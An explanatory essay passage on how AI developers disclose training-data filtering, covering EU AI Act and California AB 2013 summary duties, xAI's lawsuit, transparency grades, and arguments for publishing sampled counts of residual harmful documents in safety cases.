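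Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as measures against illegal content. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification. Its 2025 post about filtering weapons information was far more detailed but described experimental models.

Neither company's public summary includes a recall figure, a residual rate or the result of an audit. Both companies report training on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, that is at least 10 billion documents, and the residual rate in the running example would leave more than 200,000 harmful ones. The real number could be ten times higher or lower, and readers can't tell from the summaries.

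In its outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) made recommendations for reducing risk that covered training data filtering, incident tracking and further tests.

Developers have some good reasons to keep the details of their filters secret. An attacker who knew how a filter worked could write text to get past it, and competitors might copy a useful method. These reasons apply less to audit results. A developer could publish its definition of harm, the sample size, the number of harmful documents found and the reviewers' error rates without revealing how the filter works.

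### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, that the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, and that developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

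The AI Office published a template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers use it to describe their public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, and to give a general description of their measures to remove illegal content. The template does not require them to report how well those measures work, and the measures need not cover harmful text that is legal. Under the Act, the summaries should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". Regulators may learn more than the public, because developers meet most of their other obligations through confidential documents.

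The European Commission's list of those obligations includes technical documentation and a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Blankvoort and colleagues found only five published summaries in January 2026, none of them from a major developer. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's received a C+ and a D+ respectively, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. One of the two summaries from Pleias, a small French developer, received an A+ for both. These grades measure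 the quality of the document, so a developer whose data contains a lot of harmful or mislabelled text could still get an A+ for describing it honestly.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, but the law doesn't require them to state how much harmful text remained.

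xAI is suing to overturn AB 2013, California's training data law, which it calls a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

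### Arguments for and against using numbers

A numerical claim is better than a general one mainly because others can check it. A developer could truthfully write "we filter harmful content" whether its filter left 20,000 harmful documents or more than a million. If it claims that fewer than 100,000 remain, and publishes its definition of "harmful" and its sampling method, a second team with access to the data can repeat the audit and may find the claim is wrong. Readers can also compare the figures for one version of the corpus with those for the next.

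Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible figures for confidence in a safety case, but they think trying to do so improves the case. The attempt helps a developer see which doubts matter most and when further checking is no longer worth the effort.

Claims about data also go out of date more slowly than claims about behaviour. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that developers must keep updating AI safety cases, partly because people discover new abilities in a model after training. The documents a finished model learned from do not change, so an estimate of how many were harmful stays valid until the developer trains the model further, although experts may change their minds about what counts as harmful.

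Critics worry that numbers make a safety case look more rigorous than it is. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical threshold for overall risk because nobody can yet evaluate such a threshold reliably for advanced AI. This is a strong objection to putting a probability on a catastrophe, but a weaker one to counting harmful documents, because a developer can estimate that count by sampling. However, an executive might misread "fewer than 100,000 harmful documents, with 95% confidence" as 95% confidence that the model is safe.

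Even before safety cases were used for AI, critics said they could give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues cite engineers who argue that a good safety case is very hard to write and review. There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most people who work with them consider them effective.

Numbers can also mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. A developer might repeat the audit until a sample was clean, or narrow the definition to exclude documents that reviewers had found. It could guard against this by giving the definition, sample size and pass mark to an outside auditor before anyone reads a document. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company search the safety case for defeaters, because developers tend to overlook weaknesses in their own systems.

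A newer concern is that a well-written safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, attribute this to pressure to release models quickly and the growing use of AI to write the documents. They propose requiring the people who approve a release to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it. For a claim about training data, an executive might have to explain how the limit of 100,000 would change if reviewers had missed half of the harmful documents, and which parts of the data nobody had sampled.
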